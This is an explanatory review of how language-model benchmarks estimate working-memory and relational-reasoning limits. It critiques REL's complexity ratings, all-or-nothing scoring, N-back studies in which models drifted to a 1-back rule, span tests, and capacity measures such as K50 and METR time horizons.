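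The test of tools is the least informative. GPT-5.4 had a standard chemistry toolkit, RDKit, for C3 and found only 9.4% of the missing molecules. GPT-5.2 had found 12.8% without the toolkit, but GPT-5.4 was not run without it, so the toolkit's effect is unknown. RDKit is mainly useful for reading and comparing molecules. A different program, Surge, generated the full sets of molecules that the model had to complete.

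GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the REL paper, and companies have since released much stronger ones. By November 2026, the rankings in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of how reliably models answer questions, included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. REL's scores therefore show how models from around the end of 2025 did on its tests, and current models may do considerably better.

### The same step with different ratings

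REL's ratings are supposed to give the minimum number of things a solver has to consider at once, but REL does not apply this consistently. It rates C1 at 2 however long the list is, because a model can go through the molecules one by one, remembering only the shared formula and comparing it with the next molecule. A row sum works in much the same way. In REL's 3×3 example of A4, 723 + 38 = 761 and 152 + 204 = 356, so the number after 233 and 279 is 512. In a longer row, a solver can keep a running total and add or subtract one number at a time. Each step involves only the old total, the next number and the new total, yet REL rates a row of nine at 9 and a row of thirty at 30.

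The rating of A3 has the same problem. A solver can find the missing number by checking whether each number in another row appears in the incomplete one. The simplest Latin square items also ask which element is missing from a row, and psychologists rate those items as binary.

The ratings also include the result under some rules but not others. In A4, a row of n numbers has n − 1 numbers to add and one result, so a rating of n includes the result. In A5, a sum of four numbers has a rating of 4, which excludes the result. Under A4's convention, the rating would be 5.

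A7 has the least secure rating. The authors rate it at 6, but the procedure in their appendix adds only four neighbours, all from the same layer, wrapping round at the edges. The sum is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7. This small layer satisfies the rule:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

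The neighbours of the 1 in the bottom right corner are 6 and 0 and, round the edges, 5 and 4. They add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. An easier method works in any 3×3 layer that follows this rule, because three corners of a rectangle are enough to find the fourth. Here, 4 + 5 − 1 = 8, which also leaves a remainder of 1. The puzzle is rated 6, but its rule has four inputs and it can be solved with three, so the models' failure on A7 does not show that they are unable to relate six variables.

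Average accuracy fell by about 20 points from A5 to A6, but the added variable may not be the only cause. The description of A6 differs only in having a fifth number to add, so this step looks like a cleaner comparison. However, the numbers in the printed A6 example fit the rule only if the sums are modulo 11, which the description does not mention. This adds an operation to the task and removes the clue that made the A5 example easier, because the missing number no longer has to be close to those above it.

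Scores can differ widely between tasks with the same rating and size. On 9×9 grids, A3 and A4 both have a rating of 9, but GPT-5.2 solved about 91% of the A3 grids with five-digit numbers and only 21% of the standard A4 grids. With five-digit numbers, it solved only 25% of A4 puzzles even on 3×3 grids, where the rating is 3. It did much better on A5, which has a higher rating of 4. The number of variables is therefore not the main reason A4 is so hard.

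Claude's answers to A3 suggest another cause, according to the paper. Claude often discussed several possible rules and kept going back over them until it ran out of tokens. When it did settle on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude could then almost always work out the missing number. It could therefore apply a relation with a high rating once it had found it.

In chemistry, the three scores measure different things. C1 is a yes-or-no question, so guessing scores 50%, and GPT-5.2 averaged 50.1%. C2 gives half credit if the model's structure is part of the correct one and half if it contains the correct one. A model that always answered with a single carbon atom would score about 50%, well above the actual average of 38.1%. C3 measures the share of missing molecules found, and guessing would score close to zero. *Falsification logbook*, a recheck of REL's arithmetic, also finds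 that 69.5% of the drop from C1 to C3 happens between C1 and C2, which have the same relational complexity.

These problems make it hard to compare REL's numbers with the human limit of about four variables. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, where some of the REL researchers work, describes the tasks as relatively simple for humans, but the REL paper reports no human scores. People can sum a row of nine numbers with pencil and paper, so the task must not require them to consider nine variables at once.

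### When one mistake makes the whole answer wrong

In B1, an answer is correct only if the model lists every taxon involved and no others. A longer list gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so accuracy would fall as the number of taxa grew even if each one stayed equally easy to find.

Suppose a model finds each taxon independently with probability p. It then finds all four with probability p⁴, which equals 35% when p is about 0.769. With 25 taxa, the probability of finding them all is 0.769²⁵, or about 0.1%. A constant error rate per taxon can therefore reduce the success rate from 35% to almost zero, even if there is no limit on how many taxa the model can consider together.

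The project page gives scores for each number of taxa, so we can compare this prediction with the results. The last column gives the rate per taxon that would produce each observed score.

| Taxa to find | Average score | Prediction from a constant rate of 76.9% | Rate per taxon implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 59% | 39% |
| 3 | 30% | 45% | 67% |
| 4 | 35% | 35% | 77% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% | 81% |
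| 10 | 13% | 7% | 82% |
| 15 | 6% | 2% | 83% |
| 20 | 3% | 0.5% | 84% |
| 25 | 1% | 0.1% | 83% |

The scores more than double between 2 taxa and 4, probably because a stretch of DNA shared by only two of 50 sequences is hard to notice. After that, they fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts. The implied rate per taxon stays at slightly over 80% all the way to 25 taxa. If the models had a capacity of, say, six taxa, that rate should drop somewhere above six.

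This does not rule out a capacity limit. The calculation ignores taxa that a model lists wrongly, and it assumes that errors are independent, when in practice they tend to occur together. A model may get the whole list right if it finds the shared stretch of DNA and get nothing if it doesn't. Such clustering would slow the decline and could hide a limit. *Humanity's First Exam* shows how strong clustering can be when a model answers the same questions repeatedly. Claude Fable 5.2, at its low effort setting, got 91.0% of questions right on a single attempt and 87.7% right on all four attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 69%.

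In other cases the simple calculation works well. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested whether models follow the prescribed steps for judging the risk of bias in clinical trials. A model was fully consistent on a trial if it satisfied all ten conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied 98.88% of individual conditions, which predicts full consistency on 89.35% of trials, and the actual figure was 88.99%. For Qwen3 32B, a rate of 80.83% predicts 11.9%, compared with an actual 8.8%. Qwen3 32B looks almost incapable when measured by full consistency, although it satisfied about four out of five individual conditions.

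Partial credit can show how much of a decline comes from the scoring. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) includes questions whose answers are chains of one to three links. When a chain counted only if every link was right, GPT-5's recall (the share of the correct material it reproduced) fell by 36.6 points from one-link chains to three-link chains. When the same responses received credit for each correct link, recall fell by 12.8 points. About two thirds of the apparent decline therefore came from requiring complete chains.

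The same reasoning applies to the experiment with four-step instructions in B1. The shrinking gains, from 20 points with 4 taxa to none with 25, are presented as evidence that models have trouble tracking many bindings at once. But gains would also shrink if the instructions raised the success rate per taxon by the same amount at every level. An improvement that raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with 4 taxa would add about 20 points with 10 taxa, 10 with 20 and only 6 with 25. The actual gains were smaller, which may indicate some further difficulty. However, all the reported scores are multiples of 5%, so there may have been as few as 20 questions per level.

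A long series of easy steps can also cause a steep fall in accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks that repeat a simple operation, such as reversing a list or adding long numbers. Each step of an addition needs only one digit from each number and the digit carried over, so the relational complexity stays the same as the numbers get longer. Accuracy still fell from nearly perfect to very low, even on tasks where the prompt spelled out the method, so it is unlikely that the models were failing to find one.

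Raju and Netrapalli suggest that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up until the model produces a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, the noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted most of the results well, unlike a formula that assumes a constant, independent chance of error per token. A falling curve on REL could therefore reflect the length of the work even if the simple calculation for B1 is wrong.

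### What a better test would hold fixed

Several of these problems have fairly simple fixes. Stating the rule in the prompt, as Raju and Netrapalli did, would separate applying a relation from discovering it. Asking for a single number or name at every level would stop the answer from getting longer as the number of variables increases. If a task needs a list, the tester should also report how often the model gets each element right.

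Number grids can easily be tested without multiple choice. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models text versions of Raven's matrices both with eight options and with none, and used a program to check the open-ended answers. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how much of a multiple-choice score comes from ruling out implausible options, as in the A5 example.

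A tester could hold the amount of relevant information fixed by comparing one four-way interaction with two three-way interactions, as in the cake problems. B2 would be easy to adapt this way, since its tables already double in size with each mutation. The tester should vary the number of steps separately, as in Du and Sun's Latin squares, so that a long chain of simple steps is not mistaken for one complex step.

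The facts should pass the reduction test, so that no set of smaller relations is enough to answer the question. A tester can make false statements by recombining elements from true ones. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) used a similar method to study how models represent relations with three to six roles. Its scrambled versions kept the same tokens but broke the links between them, so a model could not use the words alone to distinguish true versions from scrambled ones.

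For example, every question could come with the same number of facts, each stating who played which game, where and on what day. Easier questions would depend on two of these four variables and harder ones on three or four, and every answer would be yes or no. In the hardest questions where the answer is no, any three of the details asked about would occur together in some fact, but all four never would. If the question were whether John played soccer at the school on a certain day, the model could still answer by picking out the facts about John, narrowing those to soccer and then to the school, and finally checking the day. Each of these steps is simple, so researchers would need evidence of how the model reached its answers even if the questions were well matched.

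## Checking that the model is doing the intended task

Even on well-matched questions, a low score shows a limit only if the model was attempting the intended task. Psychologists give people practice rounds, and someone who has misunderstood the instructions may ask about them, but a model usually answers without asking. The dispute over ChatGPT's score on the N-back task, a standard test of working memory, shows how misleading those answers can be.

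### Matches, lures and d′

In the N-back task, a participant sees letters one at a time and reports whether each matches the letter N places earlier. This is a short 2-back sequence. The last column gives the answers of someone who wrongly compares each letter with the one just before it.

| Position | Letter | Letter two places back | Correct answer | Type | Answer under a 1-back rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
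| 1 | K | – | No match | – | No match |
| 2 | T | – | No match | – | No match |
| 3 | K | K | Match | Match | No match |
| 4 | R | T | No match | Ordinary non-match | No match |
| 5 | R | K | No match | Lure | Match |

The second R is a lure, a wrong item that resembles a right one, because it repeats the letter one place back instead of two. To reject it, the participant has to know where the first R was, so the task depends on binding letters to positions. Raising N adds letters to keep in order but doesn't add roles to a relation, so a score on this task does not measure relational complexity.

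Accuracy is a poor summary of performance. In a block with 8 matches and 16 non-matches, someone who always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time. Psychologists therefore use two rates. The hit rate is the share of matches that the participant reports as matches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that the participant reports as matches. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

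d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A participant with 80% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Another who says "match" much more readily might have 95% hits and 50% false alarms, which gives 1.64 − 0 = 1.64. The first would be 80% accurate on the block and the second 65%, but they are about equally good at telling matches from non-matches. When the hit and false-alarm rates are equal, d′ is zero.

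Rates of 0% and 100% have no finite z-score. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of "match" answers and 1 to the corresponding number of trials. With this correction, a perfect score on this block gives a d′ of about 3.5.

### A capacity of three for ChatGPT

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2024, results first reported in May 2023), Gong, Wan and Wang gave the task to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model did 50 blocks of 24 letters each for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. Each letter arrived as a new message, and the model had to reply with "m" for a match or a dash for a non-match. They defined capacity as the N at which d′ drops to around 1. The model's d′ fell steeply as N increased and was close to 1 at 3-back, so they put its capacity at about three and called this "strikingly similar" to the human limit.

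Some of their results don't fit this reading well. When they told the model after each letter whether its last answer was right, its d′ was not significantly above 1 even at 2-back, which by their definition suggests a capacity of two. When they surrounded each letter with a few symbols such as # and %, d′ was not significantly above 1 even at 1-back, although the model had no more letters to remember. Six small open models also failed to score significantly above 1 at 1-back on the ordinary version. It is hard to believe that these models could not keep track of a single letter that was still in their input. More likely, the models were not following the instructions.

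In one variant, Gong and colleagues asked the model to think step by step but to write its reasoning after its answer, so the reasoning could help only with later letters. GPT-4 was still well above the threshold at 3-back, and they did not test it further because of the cost.

### Weak models were doing a different task

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, December 2024) reused the same letter sequences but required the model to name both letters before judging them, as in "a and k are different". This showed which earlier letter the model was using. Each test also began with a full worked example of 24 letters.

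All eight models named the right letter every time on 1-back. On 2-back, the four weakest did so 9–15% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 51%, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, 99%. Hu and Lewis then examined a weak, a middling and a strong model in three ways.

The first test checked comprehension. They gave each model 2-back instructions, followed by answers that fitted a 1-back, 2-back or 3-back rule, and measured the probability the model assigned to the letters named in each set. The weak model, Qwen 1.5 14B, assigned the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after a worked example of 2-back. The middling model, Gemma 2 27B, did the same when given only the instructions, but switched to the 2-back answers when the example was included. Llama 3.1 70B assigned the highest probability to the 2-back answers from the instructions alone.

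Hu and Lewis also checked whether the models kept to the task throughout a sequence. Qwen gave 1-back answers almost throughout. Gemma gave mostly 2-back answers at first, but 1-back answers became more common about halfway through. Averaging over the whole sequence would make Gemma look like a model with a mediocre memory. To find out why it drifted, they replaced its earliest answers with ones that followed the 1-back rule. The more answers they replaced, the more Gemma favoured 1-back afterwards. A model's earlier answers remain in its input, so a few mistakes can act as examples of the wrong task.

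Finally, they gave Llama 3.1 70B every level from 1-back to 10-back. Its performance declined gradually:

| Level | Right letter named | Correct match or non-match | Right letter named, after examples of every level up to N | Correct match or non-match, after those examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-back | 75% | 83% | 80% | 90% |
| 9-back | 66% | 78% | 80% | 90% |
| 10-back | 57% | 72% | 72% | 85% |

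The model's 72% accuracy at 10-back is barely better than always answering "different". But it named the right letter more than half the time, and it did considerably better at 10-back after more examples.

When Hu and Lewis asked the models to recite the last two or three letters before answering, even the weak models improved greatly. Hu and Lewis considered this a different task, because people would not have time to recite the letters. But the improvement confirms that the weak models had access to the letters they had failed to use.

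This undermines the estimate of three for ChatGPT, though it does not show that GPT-3.5 had no limit, since Hu and Lewis attribute poor performance to misunderstanding the task and drifting from it only "at least in part". Gong and colleagues mention a theory that working memory is limited by the ability to sustain attention despite interference, so they could reasonably reply that drifting into an easier task is itself a failure of working memory. This reply works for the middling models, but not for those that did 1-back from the beginning. Gong and colleagues would also have to give up the idea that "three" is the number of letters the model can hold.

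### The same problem in newer models

*Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same drift towards 1-back in models that process images. It used a spatial version of the task, in which an X appears in one cell of a grid and the model reports whether it is in the same cell as N grids earlier. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse when the sequences were presented as pictures than when the same sequences were presented as text.

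Liang and colleagues checked whether the model could read the grids by showing it single grids and asking for the row and column of the X. It was right on 77–82% of the pictures and only 54–70% of the text grids, so trouble reading pictures does not explain why it did better with text on the memory task. Still, it got about one picture in five wrong with nothing to remember, and a tester who skipped this check might blame all such errors on memory.

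To find out which comparison the model was making, Liang and colleagues measured how much more probability it assigned to "match" than to "non-match" for each grid. They then tested how well these scores separated matches from non-matches under a 1-back, 2-back and 3-back rule. The scores fitted the 1-back rule best, whatever the instructions. When the model was told to use the 2-back or 3-back rule, the scores barely separated matches from non-matches under that rule. This method works even when a model almost always gives the same answer, because the probabilities can still vary.

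The models tended to do better on larger grids, as ChatGPT had in Gong and colleagues' experiments. On a larger grid, the X is less likely to return to a recent cell by chance, so there are fewer lures. On 3×3 grids, the model answered "non-match" almost every time in more than half of the 1-back blocks. A tester looking only at accuracy could mistake this for a capacity below one.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with human data on 13 psychological tests. In 2-back, both people and models answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-matches, but the models also answered "match" to 33% of the ordinary non-matches, compared with 7% for people. The models' hit rate was 5 percentage points above their rate of accepting lures, compared with a gap of 37 points for people. A model that consistently did 1-back instead would rarely answer "match"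 to ordinary non-matches, so using the wrong lag cannot fully explain the models' errors.

Hou and colleagues also looked separately at the models that met a minimum standard of significantly more hits than false alarms. This standard was low, since 19 of the 32 models that passed still averaged below 60% across matches and non-matches, where guessing gives 50%. Only three reached 80%, and all three wrote out their reasoning first. The models had no practice rounds, so some may have misunderstood the task. Hou and colleagues do not treat the models' scores on remembering sequences as estimates of capacity, because the models could still see the earlier letters.

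### Limited on one test and superhuman on another

Span tests measure how long a list someone can reproduce. In forward digit span, people repeat the digits in order, and in backward digit span, they repeat them in reverse. Operation span and reading span add a second task before each new item to remember, such as checking an equation or judging whether a sentence makes sense.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave six open models these tests and N-back, varying the prompts in 30 ways. The models matched or exceeded typical human scores on every span test. They averaged 92–99% in operation span, against roughly 53% for people, and 66–98% in reading span, against 48%. De Langis and colleagues describe the models' N-back performance as only human-like.

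Five of their models also appear in Hu and Lewis's study, which makes it possible to compare four measures of the same models. The first column of figures comes from Hu and Lewis and the rest from de Langis and colleagues:

| Model | 2-back: right letter named | 2-back: correct match or non-match | 50 digits forwards | 15 digits backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 68% | 100% | 18% |
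| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 75% | 99% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 72% | 100% | 59% |
| Qwen2 72B | 81% | 74% | 100% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 82% | 100% | 83% |
| People (rough estimate) | – | 91% | 0% | 0% |

The prompts differed between the studies, and de Langis and colleagues ran compressed versions of the larger models, so small differences in scores mean little. But the two 2-back columns differ widely, since the models are fairly similar when judged by match or non-match answers, while the letters they named show that some could do the task and others could not. A model that compares each letter with its neighbour will answer "no match" nearly every time, which would give it an accuracy close to 67% if a third of the letters were matches. Llama 3.1 8B's 68% is therefore weak evidence of a human-like memory.

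Even the models' ranking depends on the test. Qwen2-7B, the sixth model, had the highest 2-back and 3-back accuracy, yet scored 0% on reversing 15 digits. Hou and colleagues found a similar contrast in a much larger group of models. On average, those models repeated nine digits in order 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people, but reversed three digits only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

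The difference between storage and processing helps to explain these results. The digits stay in the model's input, so a forward span mostly tests copying, which this kind of model does very well. Reversing a list means selecting the same digits in a different order. In N-back, the right letter changes at every step, and the model has to select it from similar letters and its own earlier answers. Hu and Lewis found that one strong model attended much more to the right letter than a weak one did, though this pattern was not clear in the Llama models.

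The human norms in such comparisons are also approximate. De Langis and colleagues estimated them from several earlier studies of different groups, and the source they cite for backward digit span tested elderly people. This imprecision hardly matters for a list of 50 digits, but it matters more for N-back, where the models' and people's scores are close.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 50 people and nine models on the same ten tasks. People had an average forward digit span of 6.88, while all nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached the test's maximum of 20. In N-back, average scores across 1-back to 3-back were 87% for people, 93% for GPT-5.4, 98% for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 99.6% for two versions of the small Qwen3-8B. ChatGPT's apparent limit of three is therefore a historical result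 about one model and set-up, not a limit of language models in general.

In the same study, Qwen3-30B Instruct scored 0% on N-back with the ordinary prompt. This score cannot reflect its memory, because guessing between the two possible answers would score far higher. The cause was probably the format of the answers or the way the program scored them. Wang and colleagues also tried a set-up in which models could keep only four short notes and had to answer from those. Restricting memory this way was expected to lower scores, and it did reduce Llama 3.3 70B's digit span from 20 to 7, but it raised Llama's N-back score from 32% to 87% and Qwen's from 0% to 85%.

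### Checks to run before calling a low score a limit

A tester can start by listing simpler rules that the model might be following and checking which one best fits its answers. The test has to include items for which the rules give different answers. In the five-letter example, the 1-back and 2-back rules differ only on the match and the lure, so a sequence with few of either would hardly distinguish them. The tester should also check the fit at each position, because an average over the whole sequence hides any drift from one rule to another.

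A model that succeeds at an easy level of the N-back task may still misunderstand a harder level, because changing N changes the rule as well as the load. In Hu and Lewis's study, every model scored perfectly on 1-back, including those that went on to do 1-back when asked for 2-back. A better check is to demonstrate the task at the level being tested, then compare scores with and without the demonstration. If the demonstration raises the score a lot, the original score did not measure a fixed capacity.

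Demonstrations can also lower scores. Hu and Lewis tried a procedure closer to the one used with human subjects, with short practice sequences and feedback after each answer. Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter 99% of the time on 2-back, but its score on 3-back fell from 93% to 62%. Testers therefore need to try several formats, including different wordings and answer labels, and to read some of the raw answers. They should keep these format changes separate from changes to the task itself. Reciting recent letters makes N-back easier because the model can write down the letters it needs, so the higher score with recitation does not show that the original wording was confusing.

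A model's errors can help distinguish a misunderstanding from a real difficulty. A model that has the wrong rule should keep choosing a letter from the same wrong position. A model that understands the rule but has trouble binding letters to positions should sometimes choose letters from either side of the correct position. Llama 3.1 70B showed the second pattern. At every level up to 9-back, it assigned the highest probability to answers from the correct position, and the probability fell about equally in both directions. Oberauer's participants made similar errors when they confused words from the same list.

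The same checks apply to questions about variables. Suppose a model has to say whether John played soccer at the school on a certain day, and it wrongly says yes whenever the person, game and place match. It may be unable to relate all four variables, or it may be interpreting the question as if the day didn't matter. A tester can keep the question the same but supply only one fact, that John played soccer at the school on a different day. A model that still says yes has probably misinterpreted the question. If it correctly says no, and starts to ignore the day only when there are many facts to combine, a limit on how many variables it can relate becomes a more plausible explanation.

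## Turning a falling accuracy curve into a capacity estimate

As the load rises, a model's accuracy usually falls gradually, even when the model is doing the intended task. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the N-back task fell gradually from 8-back to 10-back, so its estimated capacity depends on the accuracy cutoff a tester chooses. A study published in September 2026 measured how many pairs of names and values a language model can recall, and different ways of setting the cutoff gave different results.

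### Which value belongs to which name

Each trial gives the model K entities, each with one obligation, such as "Ann: sweep. Ben: cook. Cara: paint." for K = 3. In some trials, a block of unrelated filler follows. The model then has to give one entity's obligation, which takes a single token. Repeating this at different values of K produces a curve of recall against load.

The researchers measured full curves for 12 open models with up to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and ran a coarser test on 30 open models with up to 12 billion. These models are small, so their scores don't indicate what the leading commercial models can do.

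The task tests binding but requires hardly any reasoning. In a list of 24 pairs, each pair is a separate fact relating one entity to one obligation, and answering the question requires only one of them. The relational complexity is therefore binary however long the list is, and recalling 24 pairs does not show that a model can relate even three variables.

In people, binding and reasoning seem to be linked. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, gave 270 people several kinds of working memory task, including tests of binding. They found that a general factor behind the tasks was very strongly related to fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Whether binding and reasoning are linked in the same way in language models is an open question.

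### Halfway between the ceiling and chance

Raw recall is hard to compare across models because some make mistakes even with a single pair. The researchers therefore treated recall with one pair as a model's ceiling and measured how much of its advantage over guessing survives at higher loads:

retained performance = (recall with K pairs − chance) / (recall with one pair − chance)

Suppose there are 25 possible obligations, so guessing is right 4% of the time. If a model recalls a single pair 94% of the time and one of eight pairs 49% of the time, its retained performance is (49 − 4)/(94 − 4), or one half.

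The study has two capacity measures. K50 is the load at which retained performance is one half. It is read from a smooth curve, so it need not be a whole number. k*, which comes from the coarser test, is the first load on a fixed list of tested loads at which performance is strictly below the threshold. It takes less work to measure than K50 but is less precise. If the list went from 16 to 24, a model that fell below the threshold at 17 and one that fell below it at 23 would both get a k* of 24.

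Both measures depend on what counts as guessing. Psychologists have the same problem when they estimate how many items a person remembered from performance on a single list:

items remembered = list length × (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

Suppose someone sees eight words and then has to pick the one from a certain position out of four options, two from the list and two new. If they are right 80% of the time, the formula gives a capacity of 5.9 items, assuming that people who don't know the answer guess among all four options. It gives 4.8 if they remember which words were on the list and guess between those two. Oberauer found that the second assumption produced more consistent estimates across different sets of options, which supports the view that the limit is on bindings.

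A language model might guess in the same way, since all the obligations in the list are still in its input. With two pairs, a model that could identify which obligations had appeared but not whose they were would be right half the time. If chance were 4% and the ceiling 100%, its retained performance would be 48%, so a K50 of about 2 would not be evidence of binding. Reporting how often a wrong answer is another obligation from the same list would help detect this kind of guessing.

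### What the midpoint leaves out

K50 is the middle of a curve, and the steepness of the curve matters just as much. A logistic curve describes the decline with two numbers, K50 and a slope s:

retained performance = 1 / (1 + (K / K50)^s)

Rearranging it gives the load at which a model retains any chosen share q of its performance:

load = K50 × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/s)

For a model with a K50 of 8 and a slope of 1.5, (1 − q)/q is 1/9 at 90% retained performance, so the load is 8 × (1/9)^(1/1.5), or about 1.85 pairs. The model therefore falls below 90% with just two pairs, despite its "capacity of eight," so its K50 is of little use to someone who needs dependable answers.

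The choice of criterion can also reverse the ranking of two models. Here, model A is the one just described, while model B has a lower K50 of 6 but a steeper slope of 3:

| Retained performance required | Load for model A | Load for model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 16.6 | 8.7 |

Model B is better for any requirement above about 70%, and model A for any below. Neither ranking is the true one.

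The fitted curve is least trustworthy at low loads, where users who need reliable results would have to stay. By definition, every model retains 100% of its performance with one pair, but the formula gives model A only 96%. To find the load at which a model retains 90% or 95% of its performance, a tester should run many trials with two, three and four pairs instead of calculating that load from the midpoint.

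METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, applies the same formula to much stronger models, with task length in place of load. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a person would need, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), models sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy, and the formula can fit those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

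The distortion can be large. When METR's analyst counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% time horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Of the alternatives METR tried, a single slope shared by all the models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A shared slope also forces the models' ranking to be the same at every success criterion, so a tester who adopts it should check that the models' slopes are similar.

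Recall at each load is also an average over positions in the list, which can hide large differences. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how models find the item that belongs with another. One method, which relies on position, worked well at the beginning and end of a list of 20 groups but accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour in the middle. Position also helped predict errors in the September 2026 study, where recall was better for pairs near the start of the list. A model could therefore recall the first four of eight pairs almost perfectly and the last four very badly, and have the same K50 as a model that was mediocre on all eight.

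### Bigger models and newer recipes

Across 11 of the models with full curves, K50 grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.82, so tripling a model's size goes with about 2.5 times the capacity. The fit explained 73% of the variation, but individual models still fall well off the line. The researchers noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, and they say it needs a replication planned in advance.

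On the coarser test, however, k* stayed between 3 and 6 for Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For this 29-fold increase in size, the power law would predict about 16 times the capacity if it held that far.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* models so that researchers could study size while holding other things constant. Every model trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens in the same order. Pythia is therefore a good test of whether extra parameters help on their own, and in this case they seem to have helped very little. But with the data fixed, the smallest of these models had over 700 training tokens per parameter and the largest only 25, so developers who train a larger model on more data might see more benefit.

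The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because k* comes from a coarse list of loads and the power law compares models from different families, which differ in much more than size. Still, the results are a reason not to use the power law to predict what a larger model from the same family will do.

In the coarser test, a model's training recipe seemed to matter more than its size. The researchers divided the models into those with older recipes, broadly from before 2023, and those with newer ones. The median k* was 3 for the older group and 16 for the newer. A recipe here includes the training data, the design of the model and the way it splits text into tokens, so the comparison cannot show which change was responsible.

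Differences in training data could plausibly explain the gap in k*. In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) compared models with versions given further training on code. The models had to track the contents of seven boxes as objects were added, removed or moved. Extra code training clearly helped the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but made little difference to the 7-billion version. Extra mathematics training brought marginal gains at best, although some of the mathematics datasets were much smaller. These results support the general idea that training data matters, but they don't explain the gap in k*, because the task requires updating facts as well as recalling them.

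Among the models with full curves, the gap between recipes was no longer detectable in K50 after controlling for size. This sample had few newer models, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It also stopped at 3 billion parameters, and newer recipes may make more difference in larger models. The two measures may also capture different things, because K50 is relative to each model's own ceiling. Full curves for larger models would help distinguish between these explanations.

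The evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because the 30 models came from only ten families, with six each from Pythia and OLMo. Models in the same family share most of their recipe, so six Pythia models are closer to one observation than to six independent ones. The gap in k* remained when the researchers took this into account, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 13 and a p-value of 0.012. There are only 210 ways to divide ten families into six older and four newer ones, so a test that reshuffles those labels could hardly give a much lower p-value. The result is about as convincing as ten families can make it, but adding a few more could still change it.

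None of these figures is fixed by a model's design. Models trained directly on the recall task exceeded the power law's prediction by a factor of 26. The two measurements used different criteria, so this factor does not measure a gain in capacity. Still, a limit measured on a task new to the model may be a poor guide to what the model could learn to do.

### Sudden drops that come from the scoring

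A pass/fail threshold can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a tester says a model "can handle eight pairs" if it retains at least half its performance with that many. Models with a K50 of 7.0, 7.5 and 7.9 all fail, and one with a K50 of 8.1 passes. The last model looks as if it has acquired a new ability, although it is barely better than the one before it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that all-or-nothing scoring explained many reports of abilities appearing suddenly in larger models. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported cases used one of two such scores. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model's most probable option was the right one. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic answers of GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong,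 performance improved smoothly with model size. Testing with more questions also showed that small models that had seemed completely unable to do the arithmetic were above chance.

Answers in the recall task are only one token long, so mistakes cannot accumulate. But scoring each answer as right or wrong can still exaggerate a change. Suppose the correct obligation is "cook". If the model's probability for "cook" falls from 52% to 48% while its probability for "sweep" rises from 48% to 52%, the answer goes from right to wrong. Recording the probability of the correct obligation would show how small the change was.

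Some sudden changes are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites sharp transitions in continuous measures too, including some within a single training run. A tester who finds a sudden drop in recall should therefore check whether it also appears under a continuous score before interpreting it.

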